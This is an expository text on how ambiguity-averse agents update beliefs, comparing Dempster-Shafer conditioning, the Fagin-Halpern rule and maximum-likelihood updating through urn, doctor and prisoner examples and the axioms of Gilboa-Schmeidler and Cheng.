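The conflict is 4/15. Dividing the other products by 11/15 gives masses of 1/11 on red, 8/11 on black and 2/11 on {black, yellow}. Belief in black rises from 0 to 8/11, and its plausibility from 2/3 to 10/11.

The agent can combine its evidence in any order and get the same result. But multiplying the masses assumes the items of evidence are independent. *Probability Judgement in Artificial Intelligence* (2013) explains that the rule amounts to multiplying probabilities to form a joint distribution, as one would for independent chances, and then conditioning that distribution. Here the two chances are the draw and the witness's reliability. The four rows are the joint possibilities, and conditioning removes the first row because a reliable witness cannot report black when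 the ball is red.

Shafer requires the belief functions to rest on "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", a condition quoted in *Evidential Reasoning in a Categorial Perspective* (2013). With no other evidence, two such witnesses would together support black to degree 1 - 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.96. If the second is only repeating what the first said, the support should stay at 0.8, but the formula still gives 0.96.

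### From combination to conditioning

To condition on an event E, the agent combines its mass function with one that puts all its mass on E. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) sets out this derivation. The mass on each set moves to the part of that set inside E. Sets wholly outside E have no such part, so their mass, which totals Bel(not-E), is the conflict.

After conditioning, belief in A comes from the sets whose remaining part is non-empty and lies inside A. Before the cut, these were the sets inside "(A and E) or not-E", except for those inside not-E alone. Subtracting and rescaling gives

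Bel(A|E) = [Bel((A and E) or not-E) - Bel(not-E)] / [1 - Bel(not-E)].

The corresponding plausibility has a simpler formula, Pl(A|E) = Pl(A and E) / Pl(E). If all the mass was initially on single states, both formulas reduce to Bayes' rule.

In the urn, E is "not yellow" and Bel(yellow) is 0, so there is no conflict. Belief in red becomes Bel(red or yellow) = 1/3, and belief in black becomes Bel(black or yellow) = 2/3. The mass on {black, yellow} has moved entirely to black, so the two beliefs sum to one and no ambiguity remains. The agent now prefers the bet on black, worth 2/3, to the bet on red, worth 1/3, whereas under full Bayesian updating it chose red.

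The announcement is most probable under the prior with no yellow balls, which also gives black a probability of 2/3 after the announcement. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that Dempster-Shafer conditioning and maximum-likelihood updating agree in this way for every convex capacity.

### The Fagin-Halpern rule

Fagin and Halpern wanted a conditional belief function that would do for belief functions what conditional probability does for probabilities. They defined belief in A given E as the lowest conditional probability of A that any distribution in the core gives, and showed that it has a closed formula whenever Bel(E) is positive:

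Bel(A|E) = Bel(A and E) / [Bel(A and E) + Pl(not-A and E)].

Under a single prior p, the probability of A given E is p(A and E) divided by the sum of p(A and E) and p(not-A and E). This ratio is smallest when p(A and E) is as low as possible and p(not-A and E) is as high as possible. By the chain lemma, one prior can do both, because "A and E" lies inside "(A and E) or not-E", and a prior that gives this larger event its lowest probability gives "not-A and E" its highest.

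For red after "not yellow", the formula gives (1/3)/(1/3 + 2/3) = 1/3, and for black it gives 0/(0 + 1/3) = 0. The corresponding upper bounds are 1 and 2/3, so the ranges are the same as under full Bayesian updating. Fagin and Halpern proved that the result is always another belief function. This is not obvious, because the lowest probabilities over an arbitrary set of distributions need not form one. Several others had already found the formula independently, and it appears in Dempster's 1967 paper, so both ways of conditioning go back to him.

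The interval from Dempster-Shafer conditioning always lies inside the Fagin-Halpern interval. Fagin and Halpern explain this with a two-stage process. The first stage selects a group of states at random, with known probabilities, and the second selects a state from that group by an unknown method. In the urn, the groups are {red} and {black, yellow}. The Fagin-Halpern bounds allow for every possible method in the second stage. The Dempster-Shafer bounds would be correct if the second stage always selected a state in E when the group contained one. For "not yellow", this means always selecting black from {black, yellow}. When E is made up of whole groups, this assumption has no effect and the two rules agree, as they do when we learn that the ball is not red.

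*Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs* (Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, 2009) compares the rules by the weights they give to winning and losing a bet. Dempster-Shafer conditioning rescales the weight on losing as Bayes' rule would and gives the remainder to winning. The Fagin-Halpern rule treats the two weights symmetrically.

They argue that the asymmetry distorts an agent's attitude to ambiguity. Suppose an agent thinks the three colours are equally likely but puts only 70% of its weight on that judgement. It splits the other 30% equally between the best and worst payoffs an act could bring, so it values a bet on red at 0.7 × 1/3 + 0.15, or about 0.383. When the agent learns that the colour is not yellow, the Fagin-Halpern rule raises this value to 0.5. Dempster-Shafer conditioning lowers it slightly, to 0.378, even though one losing colour has been ruled out. Under Dempster-Shafer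 conditioning, the agent has become completely pessimistic, and all the weight it doesn't put on its probability judgement goes to the worst payoff.

The argument has little bearing on a maxmin agent, which was already completely pessimistic. If the agent in the example had put the whole 30% on the worst payoff from the start, both rules would value the bet at 0.304. So the difference between the rules' valuations depends on the shape of the set of priors, and for some sets it is zero.

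### What the bounds leave out

The Fagin-Halpern formula gives the right lowest probability for each individual event, but Jaffray showed that those numbers may not be enough to recover the updated set. Horie's counterexample shows how this happens. It has six states, and an event with k states has capacity k²/36. This capacity is a belief function, with mass 1/36 on each state and 1/18 on each pair. The agent learns that one of states 1, 2 and 3 has occurred. The Fagin-Halpern formula then gives each of these three states a lowest probability of 1/21 and each pair of them a lowest probability of 4/15.

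The distribution (1/21, 23/105, 11/15) satisfies all of these bounds, but no prior in the original core leads to it. Every prior in the core gives state 1 at least 1/36, so the posterior of state 1 can be 1/21 only if the prior gives E at least 21/36. Every prior also gives state 3 at most 11/36, so the posterior of state 3 can be 11/15 only if the prior gives E at most 15/36. No prior meets both conditions, so different priors attain the two bounds.

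An agent that kept only the bounds would undervalue some acts. Suppose an act pays a utility of 1 on state 1, 0.05 on state 2 and nothing on state 3. Its value is about 0.069 if every prior is updated, but 0.059 if it is calculated as the Choquet integral with the updated bounds. Acts with only two payoffs are not undervalued, because their value depends on the lowest probability of a single event, so Horie's weaker version of Pires's axiom A9 covers only such acts.

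The error also grows when evidence arrives in stages. In the same example, an agent that learns "one of states 1 and 2" in a single step gives state 1 a lowest probability of 1/12, or about 0.083. If it first learns "one of states 1 to 4", keeps only the bounds, and then learns "one of states 1 and 2", the formula gives 5/82, or about 0.061. Dempster-Shafer conditioning gives the same result in one step or in stages, because intersecting every set with one event and then another is the same as intersecting it with both at once. An agent that uses it therefore needs to keep only the mass function.

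### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule of combination comes from Lotfi Zadeh, who reviewed Shafer's book in 1984. In his example, two doctors examine a patient who has exactly one of three conditions: meningitis, concussion or a tumour. In the version given in *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*, the first doctor assigns 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to a tumour, and the second assigns 0.9 to concussion and 0.1 to a tumour.

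The only pair that does not conflict is tumour with tumour, and its product is 0.01. The rule discards the other 0.99 as conflict and divides 0.01 by 0.01, which makes a tumour certain even though both doctors thought it unlikely. The result would be the same if the doctors had each given a tumour one chance in a million, or nine in ten. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes this insensitivity to the inputs as harder to accept than the original example.

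One defence is that the answer follows from what the doctors said. The first ruled out concussion entirely and the second ruled out meningitis entirely. If neither can be wrong, only a tumour remains, and multiplying their opinions as a Bayesian multiplies likelihoods gives the same answer. The mistake would then be treating fallible doctors as infallible.

The usual remedy is to discount each source, moving some of its mass to the set of all three conditions to allow for error. With a discount of 10%, the combined masses are about 0.41 each on meningitis and concussion, 0.13 on a tumour and 0.05 left uncommitted, which looks sensible. But a discount of 1% still leaves a tumour the most likely of the three, at 0.40, so the conclusion depends heavily on the chosen discount. Others advise checking the level of conflict before trusting the result. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the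 Dempster's rule of combination* rejects both approaches as general solutions, because there is no theory for deciding in advance how much conflict is too much, and because the two sources may be equally reliable.

Other writers keep the products but treat the conflict differently. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares several of these proposals. Philippe Smets leaves the 0.99 on the empty set, as a sign that the true condition may be missing from the list. Ronald Yager moves it to the set of all three conditions, to represent ignorance. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade assign each conflicting product to the union of the two conflicting sets, so "meningitis or concussion" gets 0.81. All three proposals leave a tumour with 0.01.

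Rolf Haenni argued that the example itself is misleading, and one of his solutions lets a patient have more than one condition. *DSmT*, which advocates a rival theory, objects that this changes the problem, because Zadeh stipulated that the conditions are mutually exclusive.

The example is an objection to combining fallible sources as if they were infallible. It is a much weaker objection to conditioning, where the second source is a fact the agent has learnt for certain. Bayes' rule, like Dempster's, discards whatever contradicts that fact and rescales the rest.

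### Bounds on a probability or weight of evidence

How to condition a belief function depends on what its masses mean. In *Two Views of Belief*, Halpern and Fagin (1990) read a belief function either as giving lower bounds on an unknown probability or as measuring how strongly a body of evidence supports each event. They hold that updating makes sense on the first reading, and that Dempster's rule of combination makes sense only on the second.

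Combining probability bounds by Dempster's rule can produce clear errors. Suppose one informant knows that at least 15 of the urn's 90 balls are black, and another knows that at least 15 are yellow. Together, their reports imply that the probability of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2 and that the probability of red is 1/3. But if each informant's bounds become a belief function and Dempster's rule combines them, the probability of red comes out as 4/19, about 0.21, although both informants put it at exactly 1/3. The rule treats two descriptions of one draw as independent evidence and discards every pairing of red with another colour as conflict. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) explains that both reports concern the same unknown probability function, so they are not distinct evidence, and the agent should instead intersect the two sets of priors. Shafer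 himself made the same distinction, and Augustin and Schollmeyer quote him as writing that "a probability-bound interpretation is incompatible with Dempster's rule for combining belief functions".

On the evidential reading, the probabilities describe the evidence rather than the ball's colour. For example, the ball might already be under a cup, and the agent might have a coded note about its colour. The writer of the note chose one of two codes at random. Under the first, which has probability 2/3, the note means "black or yellow". Under the second, which has probability 1/3, it means "red". Someone with no connection to the note then establishes that the ball is not yellow. This is consistent with both decodings, so the codes keep their probabilities, and under the more likely code the ball must be black. Support of 2/3 for black is therefore reasonable here, and Dempster-Shafer conditioning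 gives that result.

A Bayesian would object that the news should count somewhat against the "black or yellow" decoding, since a black or yellow ball might well have been yellow. Working out how much requires a probability for yellow under that decoding, which the note does not provide. Dempster-Shafer conditioning doesn't need this probability because it removes a decoding's mass only when the news contradicts that decoding. Gong and Meng describe the choice as between using what E supports and using what E does not contradict.

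In Ellsberg's urn, unlike in the case of the note, 2/3 is the chance that the ball itself is black or yellow, and the unknown b is a real proportion that determines how often each colour comes up. On that description the masses are bounds, and the Fagin-Halpern rule, or better still the full set of updated priors, gives everything that follows from them. Getting the precise answer of 1/3 and 2/3 requires also assuming that the urn contains no yellow balls.

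An agent could still infer that premise. Augustin and Schollmeyer use Dubois and Prade's distinction between focusing, in which the agent applies unchanged general knowledge to the case at hand, and revision, in which the agent also changes that knowledge in response to the news. Updating every prior is focusing. Dempster-Shafer conditioning, applied to bounds, is a strong revision because the agent treats one announcement of "not yellow" as enough to settle what is in the urn.

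## Keeping only the likeliest priors, and the axioms of Gilboa and Schmeidler

An agent that uses maximum-likelihood updating treats the news as evidence about the priors themselves. It keeps only the priors in C that assigned the highest probability to the event E, a set Cheng writes as C*(E), and applies Bayes' rule to each of them. It then values each act at its lowest expected utility over the updated priors.

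In the urn, the prior with parameter b gave "not yellow" a probability of 1/3 + b. This is highest at b = 2/3, so the agent keeps only that prior. The agent now believes that the urn never had any yellow balls, assigns probability 1/3 to red and 2/3 to black, and takes the bet on black. An agent who starts with the same set but updates every prior takes the bet on red.

If C has finitely many extreme priors, the agent only has to compare the probabilities they give to E, then keep the ones that give the highest probability and all averages of them. This works because an average of two priors gives E the average of their two probabilities, so it reaches the maximum only if both priors do.

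The maximum-likelihood rule needs no special treatment for events that some priors rule out. In the urn whose black balls come in pairs, one plain and one starred, the rule keeps only the prior with b = 2/3 after the announcement "black", and under that prior the star has probability 1/2. It discards the prior that gave the announcement probability zero, since another prior made the announcement more likely. The rule fails only if every prior gave E probability zero.

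If every prior made the news equally probable, the agent drops none of them. "Not red" had probability 2/3 whatever b was, so after hearing it the agent has probabilities for black ranging from 0 to 1 under either rule.

But the maximum-likelihood rule discards a prior even if its likelihood is only slightly below the highest. Suppose C contains a prior for each composition of the urn, and someone draws a ball, announces that it is not yellow and puts it back. The announcement had a probability of 1 if the urn held 60 black balls and no yellow, and 89/90 if it held 59 black balls and one yellow, so the agent discards the second composition. The agent would now risk $100 to win a cent on the next ball not being yellow, and nine more draws without yellow would not change its beliefs.

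### Fixing the payoff outside E

The agent's original preferences did not determine whether it should favour red or black after the announcement, because the answer depended on the payoff on yellow. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, studied the effect of fixing that payoff once and for all.

In Pires's summary, Gilboa and Schmeidler define an update rule as one that takes any preference relation and any event E and returns the preferences the agent will have once it knows that E has occurred. The agent's preferences must stay the same if it learns only that some state or other has occurred, and its ranking given E must depend only on the outcomes of acts in E.

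They then consider a family of rules, each with a fixed act h. The agent prefers f to g given E if, beforehand, it preferred "f on E, h otherwise" to "g on E, h otherwise". As the urn example showed, the choice of h can change an ambiguity-averse agent's preference between f and g.

Under every rule in the family, the order in which the agent learns events doesn't matter. If the agent learns B and then D, it ends up considering a composite that gives the outcome of f when both have occurred and the outcome of h in every other state. The composite is the same if the agent learns D first, or both at once.

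With an intermediate h, though, the updated preferences can lose the maxmin form. Suppose that yellow always pays 0.5 in the urn's composites. The bet on red then has a worst-case value of 1/3 (at b = 2/3), and so does the bet on black (at b = 0), so the agent is indifferent between them given "not yellow". Now halve both prizes. The composite for red falls to a worst-case value of 1/6. The composite for black pays 0.5 on black and 0.5 on yellow, which is worth 1/3 whatever b is, so the agent strictly prefers black. But halving the prizes amounts to mixing each bet with a sure payoff of zero, and under the maxmin axioms such a mixture can't change a ranking.

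The reversal happens because the payoff on black moved from above h to no higher than h, which changed the composition the agent feared. Inside E, no act can pay more than h if h is the best available outcome, or less than h if it is the worst.

Take h to be the best outcome, with utility 1, and let a convex capacity v represent the agent's beliefs. The composite built on a bet on A pays 1 on "(A and E) or not-E" and nothing elsewhere, so it is worth v((A and E) or not-E). The composite built on a sure payoff y pays 1 outside E and y inside it, so it is worth v(not-E) + y(1 - v(not-E)). The agent's conditional value for the bet is the y that makes the two equal:

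y = [v((A and E) or not-E) - v(not-E)] / [1 - v(not-E)].

This is the formula for Dempster-Shafer conditioning. If h is instead the worst outcome, with utility 0, the two composites are worth v(A and E) and y × v(E), so y = v(A and E)/v(E). Eichberger and colleagues call this the optimistic update. For belief functions it is also the Geometric rule, which Gong and Meng trace to a 1977 proposal by Suppes and Zanotti. This rule keeps only the mass on sets that lie wholly inside E.

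For the urn after "not yellow", the results are:

| Rule | Priors used | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is the best outcome | b = 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| h is the worst outcome | b = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Full Bayesian updating | All | 1/3 | 0 |

Gilboa and Schmeidler chose the best outcome. Cheng states the resulting axiom in a form that resembles A9, the axiom Pires used for updating every prior. Write x* for the best outcome:

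if f is indifferent to x given E, then "f on E, x* otherwise" is indifferent to "x on E, x* otherwise" beforehand.

This axiom differs from A9 in that the payoff outside E is x* instead of x. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that it characterises maximum-likelihood updating for agents whose preferences have both a maxmin and a Choquet representation.

### Is disappointment a reason to drop priors?

Gilboa and Schmeidler use the agent's pessimism to defend the choice of the best outcome. According to Pires, they argue that the agent implicitly assumes the best possible outcome would have followed if E had not occurred, so its new preferences reflect disappointment that E did occur. This suits an agent that already judges acts by their worst case. *Conditioning and Updating under Cumulative Prospect Theory* calls h the agent's benchmark for the same reason. In *Do Bayesians learn their way out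 of ambiguity?*, Zimper (2011) calls the rule with the best h "pessimistic" and the rule with the worst h "optimistic".

The assumption is odd as a description of what the agent believes. An agent told "not yellow" assumes that yellow would have brought the best outcome, but if it had been told "yellow", it would have assumed the same of red or black. It is therefore disappointed by either announcement, regardless of the bets it actually holds.

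Real disappointment would not justify keeping only the likeliest priors either. Someone holding a lottery ticket that pays a fortune on yellow has good reason to regret the announcement, but the ticket carries no information about how many yellow balls were in the urn. If regret justified keeping the priors that made the announcement most likely, relief would justify the opposite. Someone who would have lost everything on yellow could keep only the prior with b = 0, which made the announcement least likely, and conclude that the ball must be red.

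The label "pessimistic" is also misleading for a maxmin agent. The pessimistic rule takes the minimum over only some of the priors, while full Bayesian updating takes it over all of them, so the "pessimistic" agent never values an act lower than the full Bayesian agent does. In the urn it values a bet on black at 2/3, where the other two rules in the table give 0. The labels fit better for agents that put some weight on the best outcome as well as the worst. For Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey's agent, which splits 30% of its weight evenly between the best and worst outcomes, the optimistic rule raises the value of a bet on red from 0.383 to 0.622, while Dempster-Shafer conditioning lowers it slightly.

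Pessimism does explain one step. Suppose an act pays the best outcome outside E and some smaller fixed amount everywhere in E. The agent's worst priors for this act are those that give not-E the least probability, and Cheng links the agent's disappointment to this minimum probability. These priors also give E the most probability, so they are the maximum-likelihood priors. The same reasoning works when payoffs vary within E if C is the core of a convex capacity, but it can fail for other sets of priors.

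A more persuasive reason for dropping some priors, and one that does not depend on payoffs or feelings, is that they predicted the news less well than others did. Gilboa and Schmeidler also have this reason in mind, since they offer their result as a roughly Bayesian foundation for classical statistics, where a standard method is to choose the hypothesis that makes the data most probable. But this reason does not justify dropping all but the likeliest priors. The evidence favours the composition with 60 black balls over the one with 59 by a ratio of 90 to 89, which is hardly grounds for ignoring the second. A statistician who estimated the urn's contents from one draw would attach a very wide margin of error to the estimate, and an agent that keeps only C*(E) discards that margin.

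### Why the two rules agree on convex capacities

The Dempster-Shafer formula came from fixing the best outcome outside E, and so far only the urn example connects it to the priors with the highest likelihood. The general connection depends on the chain lemma, by which a single prior in the core of a convex capacity can give every event in a chain its lowest probability.

Let v be a convex capacity with v(not-E) below 1, and let C be its core. The lowest probability any prior in C assigns to not-E is v(not-E), so C*(E) consists of the priors with p(not-E) = v(not-E).

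For any event A, not-E lies inside "(A and E) or not-E", so the two events form a chain, and some prior p in C gives both of them exactly the capacity's weight. This prior gives not-E its minimum probability, so it is in C*(E). It gives "A and E" the probability v((A and E) or not-E) - v(not-E). Dividing this by p(E), which is 1 - v(not-E), gives an updated probability for A equal to the Dempster-Shafer value.

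No other prior in C*(E) gives A a lower updated probability, because each gives not-E the same probability as p does and gives "(A and E) or not-E" a probability of at least v((A and E) or not-E). So the lowest probability of A under maximum-likelihood updating is the Dempster-Shafer value.

For an act with several payoffs, the chain starts with not-E and adds the states in E one payoff at a time, from best to worst. A single prior in C gives every event in this longer chain its minimum probability, so the act's lowest expected utility over the updated priors is its Choquet integral under the conditioned capacity. Two closed convex sets that give every act the same lowest value are identical, because otherwise a plane would separate some member of one set from the other set. So the updated priors are exactly the core of the conditioned capacity.

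Updating every prior lacks this last property. *Extended Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Choquet Beliefs* (2021) points out that the Fagin-Halpern rule extends the set of updated priors to the core of a convex capacity. In Horie's six-state example, where an event with k states has capacity k²/36 and E consists of states 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the Fagin-Halpern bounds made the agent undervalue some acts. With maximum-likelihood updating, the agent can keep only the Dempster-Shafer bounds without losing information.

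The same example shows that the rule doesn't always leave a single distribution. States 4, 5 and 6 together have capacity 9/36, so the surviving priors are those that give E a probability of 27/36. Among them, the lowest probability of state 1 is 16/36 - 9/36 = 7/36, which becomes 7/27, or about 0.26, after updating. The highest updated probability of state 1 is 11/27, or about 0.41. An act that pays 1 on state 1, 0.05 on state 2 and nothing on state 3 is now worth 0.276, compared with 0.069 when the agent updated every prior.

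### A set that is not a core

Cheng gives an example where the agreement fails. There are three states, and C contains three priors and all their averages. The first prior splits its probability equally between states 1 and 3, the second between states 2 and 3, and the third among all three states. The agent learns that E (state 1 or state 2) has occurred, and considers a bet f that pays 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2.

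The first two priors gave E a probability of 1/2 and the third gave it 2/3. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the third, so state 1 has probability 1/2. Full Bayesian updating also keeps the second prior, which gives state 1 probability 0.

Dempster-Shafer conditioning starts from the lowest probability of each event, which is 1/3 for state 3 and 1/2 for "state 1 or state 3". The formula then gives (1/2 - 1/3)/(1 - 1/3) = 1/4.

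| Rule | Lowest probability of state 1 given E |
|---|---|
| Full Bayesian updating | 0 |
| Dempster-Shafer conditioning of the lowest probabilities | 1/4 |
| Maximum-likelihood updating | 1/2 |

The proof of agreement requires a single prior that gives both state 3 and "state 1 or state 3" their minimum probabilities. Here the third prior minimizes the probability of state 3 and the second minimizes that of "state 1 or state 3", but no prior in C minimizes both.

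The lowest probabilities in this example form a convex capacity, but its core is larger than C. The core includes, for example, the prior (1/6, 1/2, 1/3), which gives E the maximum probability of 2/3 and gives state 1 an updated probability of 1/4. The Dempster-Shafer answer is therefore what maximum likelihood would give an agent that had not ruled out that prior. An agent that knows its set of priors is C has no reason to use the larger core instead.

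The axiom that uses the best outcome also fails here. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1. Under maximum-likelihood updating, f is worth 1/2 given E, so the axiom requires "f on E, 1 otherwise" to be as good as "1/2 on E, 1 otherwise". But the first is worth 1/2, its expected utility under (0, 1/2, 1/2), and the second is worth 2/3, its expected utility under (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

An agent that kept to the axiom anyway would have to value f at 1/4, since "1/4 on E, 1 otherwise" is worth 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 1/2. This matches the Dempster-Shafer figure, but the agent would also value a bet that pays only 0.5 on state 1 at 1/4, because its composite is worth 1/2 too. Doubling the prize would therefore add nothing. Using the best outcome as h has the same defect here as using a middling h did in the urn example.

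### A payoff that is good enough

According to Cheng, the problem is that the best outcome, 1, is not good enough. If the payoff on state 3 is t, the expected utility of the composite built on f is t/2 under (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (1 + t)/3 under the third prior, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which made E most probable. The third prior becomes the worst once t reaches 2.

| Payoff on state 3 | "f on E" composite | "1/2 on E" composite |
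|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

From t = 2 upwards, the two composites are equally good, as they should be if f is worth 1/2 given E. The required payoff grows with what f pays. If f paid 2 on state 1, the payoff on state 3 would have to be at least 4. So no single payoff is high enough for every act, and Cheng defines a separate threshold for each act and event, calling a payoff "sufficiently good" if it is at or above that threshold.

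An observer who doesn't know the set C can find the threshold from the agent's choices. Cheng's test mixes each composite with an act that yields less on E than outside it. The agent evaluates this act by a prior that makes E most probable. If the agent already evaluates both composites by such a prior, mixing provides no hedge and the agent remains indifferent between them. If it evaluates one of them by some other prior, mixing can provide a hedge and make the agent prefer one composite to the other.

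With t = 1, for instance, "f on E" and "1/4 on E" are both worth 1/2. Mixing each half-and-half with an act that pays 0 on E and 1 on state 3 leaves the first worth 1/2 but lowers the second to 5/12, so t = 1 is below the threshold. With t = 2, "f on E" and "1/2 on E" are both worth 1, and the same mixing lowers both to 2/3.

Cheng's axiom replaces the best outcome with a sufficiently good one:

if f is indifferent to x given E, then "f on E, a sufficiently good payoff otherwise" is indifferent to "x on E, the same payoff otherwise" beforehand.

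Theorem 2.7 covers an agent who satisfies consequentialism and has maxmin preferences, with the same utility function, before and after the news. By the theorem, such an agent uses maximum-likelihood updating if and only if the axiom holds for every event to which all the agent's priors give positive probability. Cheng presents this as the first axiomatic account of the rule for maxmin preferences in general.

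The main idea of the proof fits in a few lines. Let m be the highest probability that any prior gives E, and let k be the lowest conditional expected utility of f over the priors in C*(E). If the payoff outside E is sufficiently good, with utility t, the agent evaluates both composites by priors in C*(E). The composite built on f is then worth

m × k + (1 - m) × t,

and the composite built on x is worth

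m × u(x) + (1 - m) × t.

Since m is positive, the two are equal exactly when u(x) = k, and k is the value of f under maximum-likelihood updating. So the rule satisfies the axiom, and an agent that satisfies the axiom must assign every act its value under the rule.

The theorem assumes that utility has no upper limit and that C has finitely many extreme priors, though Cheng drops both assumptions in an appendix. The first ensures that the agent can always imagine a good enough payoff. The second matters because, if C has a curved boundary, the worst prior may approach C*(E) as the payoff rises without ever reaching it.

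The repair also weakens the explanation in terms of disappointment. The payoff outside E may have to exceed any payoff from f, so it no longer represents something the agent might have expected to win. It has to be large enough for the agent to worry first about the probability of E and only then about how f does inside E. The axiom thus uses the size of the payoff to make likelihood override everything else, but whether likelihood should do so was the point in dispute.

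### Two pieces of news

Maximum-likelihood updating can badly fail the requirement of Grove and Halpern that updating in steps match updating all at once.

Suppose a doctor considers two explanations for a patient's illness, and C contains a prior for each explanation and all weighted averages of the two priors. Under prior 1, the patient has a fever with probability 0.6 and, given a fever, a rash with probability 0.1. Under prior 2, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9.

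The doctor finds a fever and keeps only prior 1, which gave it a probability of 0.6, compared with 0.5 under prior 2. The rash then appears. Prior 1 made it very unlikely, but the doctor has already discarded prior 2 and can't compare the two. A colleague who learns of both symptoms together compares 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 with 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and keeps only prior 2. The two doctors have the same initial beliefs and the same evidence, but the first is left with the prior that made the evidence 7.5 times less probable.

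The order in which the evidence arrives also matters. Suppose that under both priors a rash never occurs without a fever. A doctor who saw the rash first would compare its probability under the two priors, 0.06 and 0.45, and keep prior 2. Finding the fever afterwards would change nothing.

This cannot happen when C is the core of a convex capacity. The agent learns B and then D. The event not-B lies inside "not both B and D", so by the chain lemma some prior in the core gives both events their minimum probability. That prior therefore gives both B and "B and D" their maximum probability. It is kept when the agent learns B, and no prior discarded at that stage gives "B and D" a higher probability.

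Joint selection may keep some priors that the first comparison would have eliminated, but they make no difference to the agent's valuations. For any act, the chain can continue from not-B and "not both B and D" by adding the states in which both have occurred, from the best payoff to the worst. One prior gives every event in that chain its minimum, so both procedures keep it, and it gives the act its lowest value under each. In the doctor's case, prior 1 gives "no fever" its minimum of 0.4, while prior 2 gives "not both symptoms" its minimum of 0.55. As in Cheng's example, no prior gives both events their minimum.

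The doctor can avoid the problem by keeping the original set of priors and the full medical record, and selecting again from the whole set whenever a new symptom appears. But then the doctor never permanently discards a prior, so the rule loses the simplicity it seemed to offer.

### Heyen's two urns

*Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating* (Heyen, 2017) raises an objection that applies even when agents select from the original set using the whole history. The example has two urns, one risky and one ambiguous. Each holds one white ball, one black ball and a third ball that is either white or black. A fair coin decided the colour of the third ball in the risky urn, but the method for choosing the third ball in the ambiguous urn is unspecified.

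Let w be an agent's probability that the third ball is white. If it is white, one ball in three is black. For the risky urn, w is 1/2. For the ambiguous urn, a maxmin agent with no information might let w range from 0 to 1. A bet that pays 1 on black is worth 1/2 on the risky urn and 1/3 on the ambiguous one, so the agent prefers the risky urn, as ambiguity-averse people usually do.

Now someone draws a black ball from each urn and puts it back. For the risky urn, w falls to 1/3, and the probability that the next ball is black rises to 5/9, or about 0.56. For the ambiguous urn, the prior with w = 0 made the draw most probable, so the agent keeps only that prior and values the bet on black at 2/3. It now prefers the ambiguous urn, although it saw a black ball drawn from each.

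Heyen also compares agents that start with different sets of priors for the ambiguous urn. The table gives the value each agent puts on the bet on black. The "threshold" column is for a milder rule, which keeps every prior whose likelihood is at least 4/5 of the highest.

| Initial range of w | Before the draw | Maximum likelihood | Threshold of 4/5 | Full Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 only | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
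| 1/4 to 3/4 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

Before the draw, the wider an agent's set, the less it will pay. Maximum-likelihood updating exactly reverses this order after the draw, and the milder rule also makes the agent with the widest set the keenest to bet. Full Bayesian updating preserves the order, because a set that contains another still contains it after both agents update every prior. Heyen attributes the reversal to the loss of this containment. A wider set contains more extreme priors, and an extreme prior usually predicts a given draw best.

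Heyen stresses that the agents are not dynamically inconsistent, since they bet on one ball at a time and make no plans. They also remain averse to ambiguity at every stage. The agent with the widest set values a bet on white at 1/3 after the draw, against 4/9 for the risky urn, so it hasn't come to prefer the ambiguous urn in general. After one draw, it no longer thinks there is any ambiguity in that urn, which is the overconfidence that led it to dismiss the 59-ball composition.

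A lower threshold would prevent the reversal in this case. The prior with w = 1/2 gave the black draw a probability of 1/2, which is 3/4 of the highest, so any threshold below 3/4 keeps this prior. But Heyen proves that no threshold above zero is low enough for every urn. Suppose 20 balls have unknown colours, which gives 21 possible compositions, and one prior gives each composition a probability of 1/21. As a run of black draws lengthens, the likelihood of this prior falls towards 1/21 of that of the prior certain of the blackest composition, so an agent with a threshold of 1/10 will eventually discard it.

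That result about which priors survive doesn't always reverse the bets. With the same threshold of 1/10, the agent with the widest set also keeps a prior that gives the blackest composition a weight of 1/10 and the next blackest 9/10. After a long run of black draws, this prior gives black a slightly lower probability than the even-handed prior does. So although the agent with the widest set has discarded the even-handed prior, it still values a bet on black less than the even-handed agent does.

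Heyen recommends updating every prior, starting from a set that contains no prior certain of the composition. A prior that is certain would keep the agent from learning, as happened in the ten draws from Ellsberg's urn. An agent that starts with w between 1/4 and 3/4 learns under either rule. After one black draw, it values the bet on black at 0.47 if it updates every prior and at 0.62 if it updates only the likeliest one. After ten black draws, both values are within 0.001 of 2/3.

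## When news widens beliefs, shifts them predictably or teaches nothing

A rule can give a sensible answer to one piece of news and still look bad when the agent works out what it would have believed if the news had been different. Gong and Meng (*Statistical Science*, 2021) test the rules this way on several old puzzles. The best known concerns three prisoners.

### Three prisoners

Adam, Ben and Carl are awaiting execution, and the governor has picked one of them at random for a pardon. Adam asks the guard, who knows the choice and never lies, to name one of the other two who will die. The guard says "Ben".

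The guard had to say "Ben" if Carl has the pardon and "Carl" if Ben has it. He had a choice only if Adam has it. Let q be the probability that he says "Ben" in that case. The story doesn't specify q, so Adam has one prior for each value of q from 0 to 1.

| Who has the pardon | Guard says | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | Ben | q/3 |
| Adam | Carl | (1 - q)/3 |
| Ben | Carl | 1/3 |
| Carl | Ben | 1/3 |

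As in Ellsberg's urn, two states have a known total probability, but how it is divided between them is unknown. The set of priors is the core of a belief function that puts mass 1/3 on the first two rows together and 1/3 on each of the others, so maximum-likelihood updating and Dempster-Shafer conditioning must give the same result.

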